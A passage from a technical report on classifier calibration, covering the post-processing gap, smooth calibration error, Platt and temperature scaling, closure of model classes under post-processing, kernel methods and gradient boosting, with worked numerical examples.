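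Jin and colleagues give a guarantee that does not depend on the unknown $L(f^*)$. Their method adds a set of small decision trees to the model's output, choosing the trees that minimise the squared loss. Each tree splits the cases by prediction and by group. If running the method a second time would lower the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, and rounding the outputs to finitely many values raises it by $\rho$, then the multicalibration error of the rounded predictor is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon + \rho}$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0$, the error is at most 0.01, even if the model's loss is far above that of $f^*$.

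## Can a model be calibrated while its loss is far from the best possible?

It can. The earlier model that always predicts 0.5 for equal numbers of dogs and cats is perfectly calibrated, but the square-root bound only guarantees that its calibration error is at most 0.5.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues ask how much a model's loss would fall if its outputs were changed without using the inputs again. If no simple change lowers the loss by much, the model is close to calibrated, even if its loss is far above $L(f^*)$.

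### When no change to the outputs helps

For a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if replacing each output $v$ with another number, the same for all inputs that share $v$, cannot lower its expected loss.

This is because, under a strictly proper loss, the unique best single prediction for all the inputs with prediction $v$ is their frequency of positives. If the model is calibrated, $v$ already equals that frequency, so no replacement lowers the loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing $v$ with the frequency lowers the loss. Foster and Vohra gave a similar result for squared loss in 1998, changing one output value at a time.

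The largest possible gain is the calibration term of the decomposition, which is 0.012 for the fifty cases under squared loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* and *V-ECE* (2026) both estimate this term by fitting an adjustment to the outputs and subtracting the loss after the adjustment from the loss before it. This estimate does not require $L(f^*)$, which is needed to calculate the excess risk.

### The post-processing gap

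Allowing every possible replacement is too strict for a model with continuous outputs. In the earlier two-input example, the model predicts $1/2 - \varepsilon$ for an input with label 0 and $1/2 + \varepsilon$ for an input with label 1. Replacing predictions below 1/2 with 0 and predictions above 1/2 with 1 reduces the squared loss by almost 1/4, even though the original predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the constant 1/2, which is calibrated.

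Błasiok and colleagues rule out such jumps. Their adjustments replace $v$ by $v + h(v)$, where the change $h$ is 1-Lipschitz and the new prediction stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared loss that such a change can achieve:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}(y - f)^2 - \inf_h\, \mathbb{E}\big(y - f - h(f)\big)^2.$$

Such an adjustment can merge two predictions but cannot reverse their order, and it can at most double the distance between them. In the two-input example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best adjustment moves the predictions from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the loss by only 0.0097.

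Their main theorem ties the gap to the smooth calibration error:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

Both halves come from expanding a square. A change $h$ lowers the squared loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f)\,h(f)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(f)^2\big].$$

The upper bound holds because $h$ is 1-Lipschitz and stays between −1 and 1, so it is one of the functions in the definition of the smooth calibration error. The first term is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$, and the second term can only reduce the gain.

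For the lower bound, we take any function $w$ from that definition and let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,w(f)]$ be its correlation with the residual. Since $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, the change $h = \beta w$ is also 1-Lipschitz. Adding $h$ to the predictions lowers the loss by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[w(f)^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $|w| \le 1$. Choosing the $w$ with the largest correlation gives a reduction of at least $\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2$. We move any adjusted predictions outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. This brings them closer to both possible labels, so it cannot raise the loss, and the change remains 1-Lipschitz.

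Neither constant in the theorem can be improved. If a model predicts $1/2 + \varepsilon$ for a fair coin, the gap is $\varepsilon^2$ and the smooth calibration error is $\varepsilon$, so the lower bound holds with equality. In the two-input example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the smooth calibration error is 0.0049, so the upper bound is 0.0098, almost equal to the gap of 0.0097. In the example with fifty cases, changing 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.2 satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the gap is the full 0.012, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.0008 and 0.056.

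An adjusted predictor is still a predictor, so its loss cannot be lower than $L(f^*)$. The gap therefore never exceeds the excess risk, and

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{gap}(f)} \le \sqrt{L(f) - L(f^*)}.$$

The square-root bound for smooth calibration error is thus a special case of the theorem. The gap can be much smaller than the excess risk. For example, once we recalibrate the fifty cases, the gap is zero but the excess risk is still 0.036.

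The guarantee is weaker for the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor, because the bound involves a second square root. Guaranteeing a distance below 0.06 would require a gap of about $10^{-8}$, which is too small to measure on an ordinary test set.

### Why cross-entropy needs adjustments to the logit

The same definition fails for cross-entropy, because a confident mistake can add any amount to the loss. Błasiok and colleagues take two equally common inputs with true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and a model that predicts $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the loss grows without limit because one label in ten receives a probability of only $\varepsilon$. A Lipschitz change can move the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9, which lowers the loss by about 1.1 nats when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and about 13.5 nats when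 $\varepsilon = 10^{-60}$. No constant multiple of the smooth calibration error can bound this reduction.

The remedy is to adjust the logit, $t = \log\frac{v}{1 - v}$. This is the number that a neural classifier computes just before the sigmoid (the logistic function $\sigma$) turns it into a probability. As a function of the logit, the cross-entropy is

$$\log(1 + e^t) - yt.$$

The derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit $t$ is $\sigma(t) - y$, the residual with the opposite sign, so moving a logit by one unit changes the loss by at most one nat. The second derivative, $\sigma(t)(1 - \sigma(t))$, is at most 1/4. Logits are also the natural place for adjustments because new layers in a network normally go before the sigmoid.

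The dual post-processing gap is the largest reduction in cross-entropy from replacing $t$ by $t + h(t)$, where $h$ is 1-Lipschitz and stays between −4 and 4. The matching dual smooth calibration error, $\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}}$, is the largest correlation between the residual and a function of the logit that is 1/4-Lipschitz and stays between −1 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}_{\text{dual}} \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}}, \qquad \mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \mathrm{smCE}_{\text{dual}},$$

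and that these constants are the best possible.

The proof is similar to the one for squared loss. Because the second derivative lies between 0 and 1/4, a change $h$ lowers the loss by at most $\mathbb{E}[(y - f)h(t)]$ and by at least that amount minus $\mathbb{E}[h(t)^2]/8$. Dividing $h$ by 4 gives one of the functions in the dual definition, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, if $w$ is such a function with correlation $\beta$, then $h = 4\beta w$ lowers the loss by at least $4\beta^2 - 16\beta^2/8 = 2\beta^2$. The last inequality holds because the sigmoid is 1/4-Lipschitz, so every smooth function of the prediction is a sufficiently smooth function of the logit.

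In the example with tiny $\varepsilon$, the change can move each logit by at most 4, so the gain stays near 0.4 nats however extreme the predictions are. The dual smooth calibration error is about 0.1, so the upper bound on the gain, $4 \times 0.1$, is almost exact.

Combining the inequalities gives $\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{gap}_{\text{dual}}/2}$. The 2 matches the curvature constant $c$ for cross-entropy, so a dual gap of 0.02 nats gives the same limit of 0.1 as the earlier excess risk of 0.02 nats. But a small dual gap is much easier to achieve than a small excess risk.

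Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to most other proper losses. They replace the logit with a prediction's loss if the label were 0 minus its loss if the label were 1. For squared loss this difference is $2v - 1$, which is the prediction rescaled, so adjusting the prediction itself worked for that loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the equivalence to more than two classes in order to study language models.

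### Gains that a small smooth calibration error does not rule out

A model with a small gap can still lead to bad decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe a population in which three quarters of the labels are 1, so the constant prediction 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. Another model predicts very slightly less than 0.75 whenever the label is 1 and very slightly more whenever it is 0. Its smooth calibration error is close to zero, but a person who acts on predictions of 0.75 or more is wrong every time.

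If a missed positive costs 0.25 and a false alarm costs 0.75, the expected cost is 0.375, and reversing every decision would reduce it to zero. The theorem does not cover this gain because the adjustment reverses the order of the predictions, and because the cost jumps at a threshold, whereas squared loss changes gradually. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that smooth calibration error characterises the possible gain if both the loss and the adjustment are Lipschitz.

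The ordinary calibration error gives a stronger guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues prove that for any threshold decision with costs of this form, no adjustment of the outputs can lower the expected cost by more than $\mathrm{CE}(f)$, which is about 0.375 in their example. But nobody can estimate this error reliably when the outputs are continuous (see the first section).

They propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error, defined as the largest value of $|\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\mathbf{1}\{f \in I\}]|$ over all intervals $I$ of predictions. No monotone adjustment of the predictions can improve a threshold decision by more than twice this error. When the error is estimated from $n$ samples, the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

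### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

In the counterexample from the start of the report, $x$ runs from −3 to 1 for label 0 and from −1 to 3 for label 1. Half of all cases fall in the overlap, where $f^*$ is 1/2. The value of $f^*$ is 0 to the left of the overlap and 1 to the right.

By symmetry, the best logistic regression has no intercept. Setting the derivative of the expected cross-entropy to zero and solving numerically gives a slope of about 1.45. At $x = 0.9$ the model predicts 0.79, but the true probability is 0.5. Just outside the overlap, at $x = 1.1$, it predicts 0.83, although every label there is 1. The model is overconfident inside the overlap and underconfident outside it.

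No two values of $x$ get the same prediction, so the calibration error is the average distance between $f$ and $f^*$, which is about 0.118. Of this, 0.084 comes from the overlap. For the same reason, the grouping loss is zero, and the calibration term of the decomposition equals the whole excess risk of 0.078 nats.

A Lipschitz change to the logit recovers more than half of that. The change sets every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero, so all predictions between 0.29 and 0.71 become 0.5. It replaces each logit $t$ above 0.9 with $2(t - 0.9)$ and each logit $t$ below −0.9 with $2(t + 0.9)$. The prediction at $x = 0.9$ falls from 0.79 to 0.69, and the prediction at $x = 2$ rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

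| Predictor | Cross-entropy (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression with adjusted logits | 0.382 | 0.050 |
| $f^*$ | 0.347 | 0 |

The dual gap is therefore at least 0.042 nats. The dual smooth calibration error is about 0.018, so by the theorem the gap is at most 0.071 nats. Logistic regression cannot achieve this gain because its logit is linear in $x$, and the adjusted logit is flat in the middle and steeper at the sides. A network with more layers could represent the adjusted logit, and Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that few gains of this kind remain in well-trained networks.

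A wrong model can still be calibrated. In simulations by Rossellini and colleagues, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability is a mixture of the straight line $x$ and the parabola $(1 - 2x)^2$. When the true probability is just the parabola, the best logistic regression has a slope of zero and predicts 1/3 for every $x$. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, although its squared loss is 0.089 above the minimum.

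A model fitted to a finite sample will have a slope slightly different from zero. Every input then gets its own prediction, and the ordinary calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.26, while the smooth calibration error hardly changes. The ordinary error is larger because the tiny differences between predictions contain information about the label that only a very steep adjustment could extract.

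### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

In practice, people search for gains with much simpler adjustments. Platt scaling replaces the logit $t$ by $at + b$. Temperature scaling drops $b$ and fits only $a$, which must be positive. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. The name comes from physics, where $1/a$ corresponds to a temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards 1/2. With more than two classes, the method multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it never changes which class has the highest probability.

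For the fifty cases, the best value of $a$ is about 0.56, which moves 0.8 to 0.68 and 0.1 to 0.23 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This removes about nine tenths of the calibration term in the cross-entropy and lowers the calibration error from 0.08 to about 0.03. Adjusting a single number works well here because the model was overconfident in both its high and low predictions.

If either method lowers the expected loss, the model is miscalibrated, because applying a function to a calibrated model's outputs cannot lower a proper loss in expectation. With held-out data, the gain must also be larger than sampling noise would explain. If $a$ is at most 2 and no logit moves by more than 4, the adjustment is one of those included in the dual gap, so the gain is a lower bound on that gap.

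A zero gain is much weaker evidence. The loss is convex in $a$, so temperature scaling gains nothing exactly when the derivative at $a = 1$ is zero. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives that, for a single case, this derivative is the residual times the logit, up to sign. A zero gain therefore means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f)\,t\big] = 0.$$

Equivalently, as Mattei and Loureiro note, the model's actual cross-entropy equals the cross-entropy we would expect if its probabilities were correct. If Platt scaling gives no gain, $\mathbb{E}[y - f] = 0$ must also hold, so the average prediction equals the base rate. These two equations do not guarantee perfect calibration, which requires $\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,w(f)] = 0$ for every bounded function $w$.

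The logistic regression on overlapping classes satisfies both equations. Rescaling and shifting its logit produces another logistic regression, and ERM has already found the one with the lowest loss. Platt scaling therefore cannot reduce the loss, even with unlimited data, and the calibration error stays at 0.118. *Rethinking Early Stopping* uses the loss after temperature scaling as a quick estimate of the refinement term. In this example, that would put refinement at 0.424 nats and calibration at zero, whereas the correct values are 0.347 and 0.078 nats.

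The same reasoning applies to any unpenalised logistic regression with an intercept, as long as we measure the gain on the training data. The result can differ on new data. In the earlier example with 2,000 cases and 100 inputs, the calibration slope was about 0.72, so shrinking the logits would lower the loss on new cases but not on the training set. Mattei and Loureiro describe this as an apparent paradox, since training and temperature scaling minimise the same loss. They suggest overfitting as one explanation, because a large network can overfit its training set and a single temperature hardly can, but they add that results on high-dimensional logistic regression suggest a more complicated explanation.

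Temperature scaling can also go wrong if there is too little held-out data. If the model classifies every held-out case correctly, the loss keeps falling as $a$ increases, and temperature scaling would make every prediction certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $a \le 1$, so that the adjusted model is never more confident than the original.

A zero gain from Platt scaling does prove calibration if the frequency of positives at logit $t$ has the form $\sigma(at + b)$ for some $a$ and $b$, because Platt scaling can then produce the calibrated predictor. The Gaussian model of Li and Sur meets the analogous condition with a probit curve, which is why Platt scaling worked there. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case without this property. The original model has four equally likely outputs (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), and Platt scaling leaves it miscalibrated even with infinite data. *On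 the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) looks for conditions on the data under which temperature scaling provably fails but changes to training succeed.

Some versions of Platt scaling use the predicted probability instead of the logit, and these can make a calibrated model less calibrated. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that no choice of parameters then leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a calibrated model outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. The best adjustment of this kind changes them to about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.025. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recommends transforming probabilities, for example with the logit, before applying Platt scaling.

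Isotonic regression searches the much larger family of non-decreasing functions. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its cutoff calibration error after fitting on $n$ held-out cases is at most

$$\frac{30 + 2\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

whatever the distribution and the original model. With 95% confidence this is 0.035 for a million cases but 0.35 for ten thousand, so the guarantee is of little use for small samples. For people who prefer Platt scaling because it often works well with few data, they suggest checking the cutoff calibration error of the fitted curve and predicting the base rate for everyone if the error is too large. This gives a similar guarantee, but whenever the check fails, the predictions no longer distinguish one case from another.

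## Which model classes and regularisers come with a calibration guarantee?

A model is nearly calibrated if its post-processing gap is small. One way to get a small gap from training is to minimise the loss over a model class that already includes the models produced by simple adjustments of the outputs. If such an adjustment would lower the loss, minimisation would have found the adjusted model.

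### Closure under post-processing

A class is closed under post-processing if, for every model $f$ in it, the class also contains $f + h(f)$ for every 1-Lipschitz change $h$ that keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues consider a learner that minimises

$$L(f) + \lambda\,\mu(f)$$

over a closed class, where $L$ is the expected squared loss, $\mu(f)$ measures the complexity of the model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is structural risk minimisation. They assume that an adjustment raises $\mu$ by at most 1, and prove that the minimiser then has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt\lambda$.

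The proof takes two lines. Let $\hat f$ be the minimiser and $\tilde f = \hat f + h(\hat f)$ any adjusted version of it. Since $\tilde f$ also belongs to the class,

$$L(\hat f) + \lambda\mu(\hat f) \;\le\; L(\tilde f) + \lambda\mu(\tilde f) \;\le\; L(\tilde f) + \lambda\mu(\hat f) + \lambda.$$

Subtracting $\lambda\mu(\hat f)$ from both ends shows that no adjustment lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$. The post-processing gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the error is at most 0.01, however far the loss is from $L(f^*)$. For cross-entropy with adjustments to the logit, the same argument bounds the error by $\sqrt{\lambda/2}$.

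Decision trees satisfy the conditions easily. A tree sorts the inputs into leaves and gives every input in a leaf the same prediction, so an adjustment only relabels the leaves. If the penalty counts leaves or levels, relabelling doesn't raise it, and the minimiser has no gap for any $\lambda$. Błasiok and colleagues also have in mind neural networks of limited width, with depth as the complexity measure. An adjustment then adds a few layers, and if it adds $k$ layers, the bound becomes $\sqrt{k\lambda}$.

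Linear logistic models are not closed, because a logit that has been transformed nonlinearly is no longer linear in the inputs. The earlier logistic regression on two overlapping classes had a dual gap even without a penalty, so lowering $\lambda$ cannot remove that gap.

The theorem assumes that the learner minimises the loss over the whole population. A tree that minimises it only over the training sample can be badly calibrated. Suppose $f^*$ is 0.6 for every input, and a tree grows until each leaf holds a single training case. It then predicts 1 in about 60% of the space and 0 in the rest. It is perfectly calibrated on the training data, but on new data 60% of cases are positive whichever value it predicts, so the calibration error is about 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a hundred cases per leaf, each leaf's frequency would typically be off by about 0.05.

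### From the population to a training sample

The first half of the argument carries over to real data unchanged. A training sample is itself a probability distribution that gives each case a weight of $1/n$, so the theorem applies to it directly. If the optimiser stops at a model whose penalised training loss is $\tau$ above the minimum, the smooth calibration error on the training sample is at most

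$$\sqrt{\lambda + \tau}.$$

The other half is to show that the error on new cases is not much larger. That depends on how easily the class can fit noise, which Rademacher complexity measures. Give each of the $n$ inputs a random sign $\xi_i$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and look for the model whose outputs correlate best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(x_i).$$

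The complexity is zero for a class with only one model and 1/2 for a class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, as the fully grown trees can.

Futami and Nitanda use this quantity in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists under the new title *Smooth Calibration Error*. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the training and population values of the smooth calibration error differ by at most

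$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt n} + C_2\,(\log 2n)^2\,\mathfrak{R}_{2n}(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(3/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every model in the class at once, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified constants. The bound does not require closure.

Smooth calibration error is harder to analyse than an ordinary average loss because the Lipschitz function with the largest correlation depends on all the cases, so the terms of the sum are not independent. Futami and Nitanda address this by showing that replacing one case changes the maximum correlation only slightly. Their method introduces into the bound a factor of $(\log 2n)^2$, which is about 210 for a million cases.

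### Kernel methods: where closure holds and where it fails

Kernel methods are flexible enough that they might satisfy closure, and simple enough to analyse exactly. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The model is $f = b + u$, where $b$ is a constant and $u$ is a weighted sum of the functions $k(x_i, \cdot)$, one centred on each training case. The function $u$ belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose norm $\|u\|$ is large for functions that vary sharply. Kernel ridge regression minimises the training squared loss plus $\lambda\|u\|^2$. Kernel logistic regression replaces the squared loss with cross-entropy and models the logit instead of the probability.

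Whether the space is closed depends on how smooth its functions have to be. Take the Laplace kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-|x - x'|/s}$, with a single numerical input. Its squared norm is

$$\|u\|^2 = \frac{1}{2s}\int u(x)^2\,dx + \frac{s}{2}\int u'(x)^2\,dx.$$

A Lipschitz adjustment at most doubles the slope of $f$, so the integrals stay finite. The constant $b$ absorbs any overall shift. The adjusted function is therefore still in the class.

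With $d$ inputs, the norm of the Laplace kernel's function space involves $(d+1)/2$ derivatives. A Lipschitz adjustment may have a corner, for example at 0.3 if it leaves predictions below 0.3 unchanged and stretches those above. A corner is too rough for the space once $d$ is 2 or more, so the space is not closed under these adjustments. The Gaussian kernel's space is not closed under them even with one input, because every function in it is infinitely differentiable.

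Recalibration is a practical case of one-dimensional inputs, because its only input is the original model's output. A Laplace kernel method can learn the correction.

### Does the penalty stay under control?

Besides closure, the other condition is that an adjustment raises the penalty by at most 1, and a squared norm does not satisfy this in general. Restricting the class to models with a norm of at most 1 doesn't help, because a class with bounded norms can't be closed. Closure would let us add a constant to the predictions repeatedly, and the norm would grow without limit. Leaving $b$ out of the norm removes this problem, but a similar one remains. An adjustment can also double the differences between predictions near some value, and ten such adjustments in a row make the slope there about a thousand times steeper.

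The proof, however, only requires a bound on how much an adjustment can increase the fitted model's penalty. In the one-dimensional Laplace case, an adjustment at most doubles both $u$ and its slope, so the squared norm at most quadruples and the training gap is at most $3\lambda\|u\|^2$. This bound is useful if the fitted model has a moderate norm, but the norm can grow as $\lambda$ shrinks.

For an exact minimiser we can do better by looking at small changes to the model. At the minimum of the ridge objective, the derivative in every direction $v$ of the space is zero, which means that

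$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,v(x_i) = \lambda\,\langle u, v\rangle.$$

Because $b$ is not penalised, the residuals also average to zero. Let $w$ be any 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction and take $v = w(f) - w(b)$. At every point, $v$ and its slope are no larger in magnitude than $u$ and its slope, so $\|v\| \le \|u\|$ and the correlation with the residuals is at most $\lambda\|u\|^2$. If $u$ stays between −1 and 1, the choice $w(f) = f - b$ attains this bound, so the smooth calibration error on the training data is exactly $\lambda\|u\|^2$.

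For other kernels, this argument no longer gives the upper bound, but it still shows that the training error is at least $\lambda\|u\|^2$. The penalty pulls predictions towards the average, so the model is underconfident on its training data by a computable amount.

A small example shows how the guarantee compares with the actual error. Half of the inputs lie at one point, where 80% of the labels are positive, and the other half lie at a distant point, where 20% are. With unlimited data, the fitted predictions are $0.5 \pm a$ with $a = 0.3/(1 + 2\lambda)$, and $\|u\|^2 = 2a^2$, which is small enough for the theorem's bound of $\sqrt\lambda$ to apply.

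| $\lambda$ | Predictions | Smooth calibration error | Bound $\sqrt\lambda$ | Calibration error | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.0017 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0041 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.242 |

The smooth calibration error first rises with $\lambda$ and then falls, because an extreme penalty forces both predictions towards the base rate of 0.5. In the limit, the model is calibrated but uninformative. The ordinary calibration error keeps rising until the two predictions merge, then drops to zero. The bound only grows with $\lambda$, so it doesn't reflect either decrease.

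Calibration also depends on what the penalty shrinks the model towards. Without the free constant $b$, an extreme penalty would make kernel ridge regression predict 0 for everyone, and the smooth calibration error in this example would approach 0.5.

### What rate remains after tuning the penalty?

With limited data, a small $\lambda$ has a cost too, because it allows more complicated models. The fitted $u$ never has a norm above $1/\sqrt\lambda$, since predicting 0 for everyone costs at most 1. For a kernel whose values never exceed 1, functions with a norm of at most $R$ have a Rademacher complexity of at most $R/\sqrt n$. Allowing the full range of norms and adding $\sqrt\lambda$ for the training error leads to a bound of the form

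$$\sqrt\lambda + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda n}},$$

plus a small term for the confidence level. For a fixed $\lambda$ the second part shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which sounds like a fast rate, but the first part doesn't shrink at all. To make the whole bound go to zero, $\lambda$ must fall as $n$ grows. The best choice is $\lambda = C/\sqrt n$, and the bound is then $2\sqrt C\,n^{-1/4}$.

A direct calculation for kernel ridge regression gives $C = 30$. With fewer than about 14,000 cases, the bound is then above 1 and therefore uninformative. With a million cases, the bound on smooth calibration error is 0.35, and halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

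Even this is optimistic, because the two parts rest on different assumptions about the norm. The first part is $\sqrt\lambda$ only if an adjustment raises the squared norm by at most 1. The second part allows squared norms up to $1/\lambda$, and for a model with a norm that large, an adjustment could raise the penalty term by a constant amount however small $\lambda$ is. A bound that used the fitted norm in both places would be more reliable, and also tighter for models with small norms.

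A guarantee is also possible without closure. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function. If $f^*$ has a norm of at most 1 in the space, a standard argument bounds the excess risk by about $\lambda + 20/\sqrt{\lambda n}$, and the smooth calibration error by the square root of that. The best $\lambda$ is now proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, and the calibration bound to $n^{-1/6}$. With a million cases the calibration bound is about 0.37, close to the other bound, but halving it takes 64 times as much data.

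This second guarantee is the same square-root bound on excess risk. It works because the model approaches $f^*$, so it doesn't explain how a model could be calibrated while its loss is still high. If $f^*$ is not in the space, the approximation error still goes to zero with $\lambda$, but can do so arbitrarily slowly.

Simulations are consistent with the direction of these results. With two overlapping Gaussian classes and 10,000 training cases, the smooth calibration error of kernel ridge regression is U-shaped as $\lambda$ goes from 0.0001 to 100, because small values overfit and large values shrink the predictions too much. Kernel logistic regression has a similar curve, except that at the largest values of $\lambda$ its error falls towards zero as the predictions approach the base rate.

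The recalibration setting gives similar results on real images. The base models were small neural networks trained on 16,000 cases from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and about 23,000 from PCam, a collection of tissue images. Kernel ridge and kernel logistic regression then learned corrections from up to 1,000 further cases. The smooth calibration error fell as the number of these further cases grew, and beyond some point a stronger penalty generally raised it. These trends don't test the constants in the bounds.

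### Gradient boosting

Boosted trees have no explicit norm penalty, yet practitioners often find them well calibrated. Futami and Nitanda offer an explanation based on the functional gradient, which is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the predictions rather than the model's parameters, and has one number for each training case. When the loss is cross-entropy and the predictions are logits, the functional gradient is the residual with the opposite sign. The dual smooth calibration error on the training data is therefore the largest correlation between the negative functional gradient and a suitably smooth function of the logit.

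Gradient boosting builds a model from many trees, choosing each one to correlate as strongly as possible with the negative functional gradient. If the trees can approximate smooth functions of the current logit, the algorithm will find and reduce any remaining miscalibration.

The version that Futami and Nitanda analyse starts with a logit of 0. In each round it takes a weighted average of the current logit and a new tree, with weight $1/(t+2)$ on the tree in round $t$, counting from zero. The trees output values between $-B$ and $B$, with $B \ge 2$. If the trees are at least as deep as the number of inputs $d$, the theorem states that the best of the first $T$ rounds has a training error of at most

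$$\frac{C B^2}{T + 2}.$$

For a fixed $B$, the stated bound can't hold without a further condition. Suppose the input is a single number whose sign determines the label, and half of the labels are 1. With $B = 2$, each tree outputs 2 on the positive side and −2 on the negative side. The averaged logit approaches these values but never passes them, so the predictions never go above 0.88 or below 0.12, although every label is certain. The dual smooth calibration error stays above 0.059 in every round, while the bound goes to zero as $T$ grows.

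The obstacle is again that the class is not closed under the adjustment that would correct this model. The adjustment pushes the logits beyond $B$, and no average of the trees can exceed $B$. In practice a larger $B$ makes the problem negligible, since for $B = 5$ the error settles at about 0.007.

The depth requirement is a more serious limitation. With twenty inputs, a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. For trees of depth $m$ and $n$ cases, the bound for new data contains a term of order $\sqrt{2^m/n}$, times logarithmic factors. At depth 20 with a million cases, this term is about 1 before the logarithmic factors. Futami and Nitanda summarise the result as an error of $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, but this treats the depth as a constant. They acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice, which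 the theorem doesn't explain.

Trees would not need to be so deep if they could split on the current prediction. Suppose the residual has a correlation of at most $\varepsilon$ with every rule of the form "the prediction is above $v$", including the rule that always applies. Any 1-Lipschitz function on the range from 0 to 1 is a constant plus a weighted sum of such rules with total weight at most 1, so the smooth calibration error is at most $2\varepsilon$. A tree with a single split can represent each rule, however many inputs there are. The trees in MCGrad can already split on the current prediction.

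### Kernel boosting

Kernel boosting uses kernel functions in place of trees. Each step adds

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,k(x_i, \cdot)$$

to the logit, where $\eta$ is the step size. Futami and Nitanda assume that some function in the kernel's space separates the training labels with a margin $\gamma$, meaning that it is at least $\gamma$ on every positive case and at most $-\gamma$ on every negative one. If the logit starts at 0, the average of the models from the first $T$ steps then has a training error of at most

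$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log 2}{\eta T}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, bringing this down to 0.05 takes about 28,000 steps. More steps also make the model more complex, since the norm of the logit can grow like $\sqrt{\eta T}$, and the bound on the error for new cases grows with that norm. The number of steps thus acts like $1/\lambda$ in kernel ridge regression. Balancing the two parts to reach a smooth calibration error of $\varepsilon$ requires a sample of order $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^4)$, which is 16 million cases for $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, before constants and logarithms.

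The margin assumption makes this guarantee much narrower than the one for trees. The proof bounds the smooth calibration error by the average size of the residuals, $|y - f(x)|$, and then shows that they shrink. But residuals can shrink to zero only if the model predicts the labels. When $f^*$ is 0.7 for every input, the perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.7 has an average residual of 0.42. For the same margin to hold as the sample grows, the inputs must almost determine the labels, so the theorem also guarantees a low error rate. Futami and Nitanda call the assumption strong, and point out that calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy and should need a weaker assumption.

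## How do gradient descent and early stopping affect calibration?

The guarantee for kernel boosting assumed that the inputs almost determine the labels. Training data can satisfy this assumption by accident, because a linear model with at least as many weights as training cases can usually fit every label, even random ones. The training cross-entropy then has no minimum, since scaling up weights that fit every label always lowers it. ERM alone no longer determines a predictor, so the predictions depend on the training algorithm and on when it stops.

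### The maximum-margin limit

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \hat L(w_t).$$

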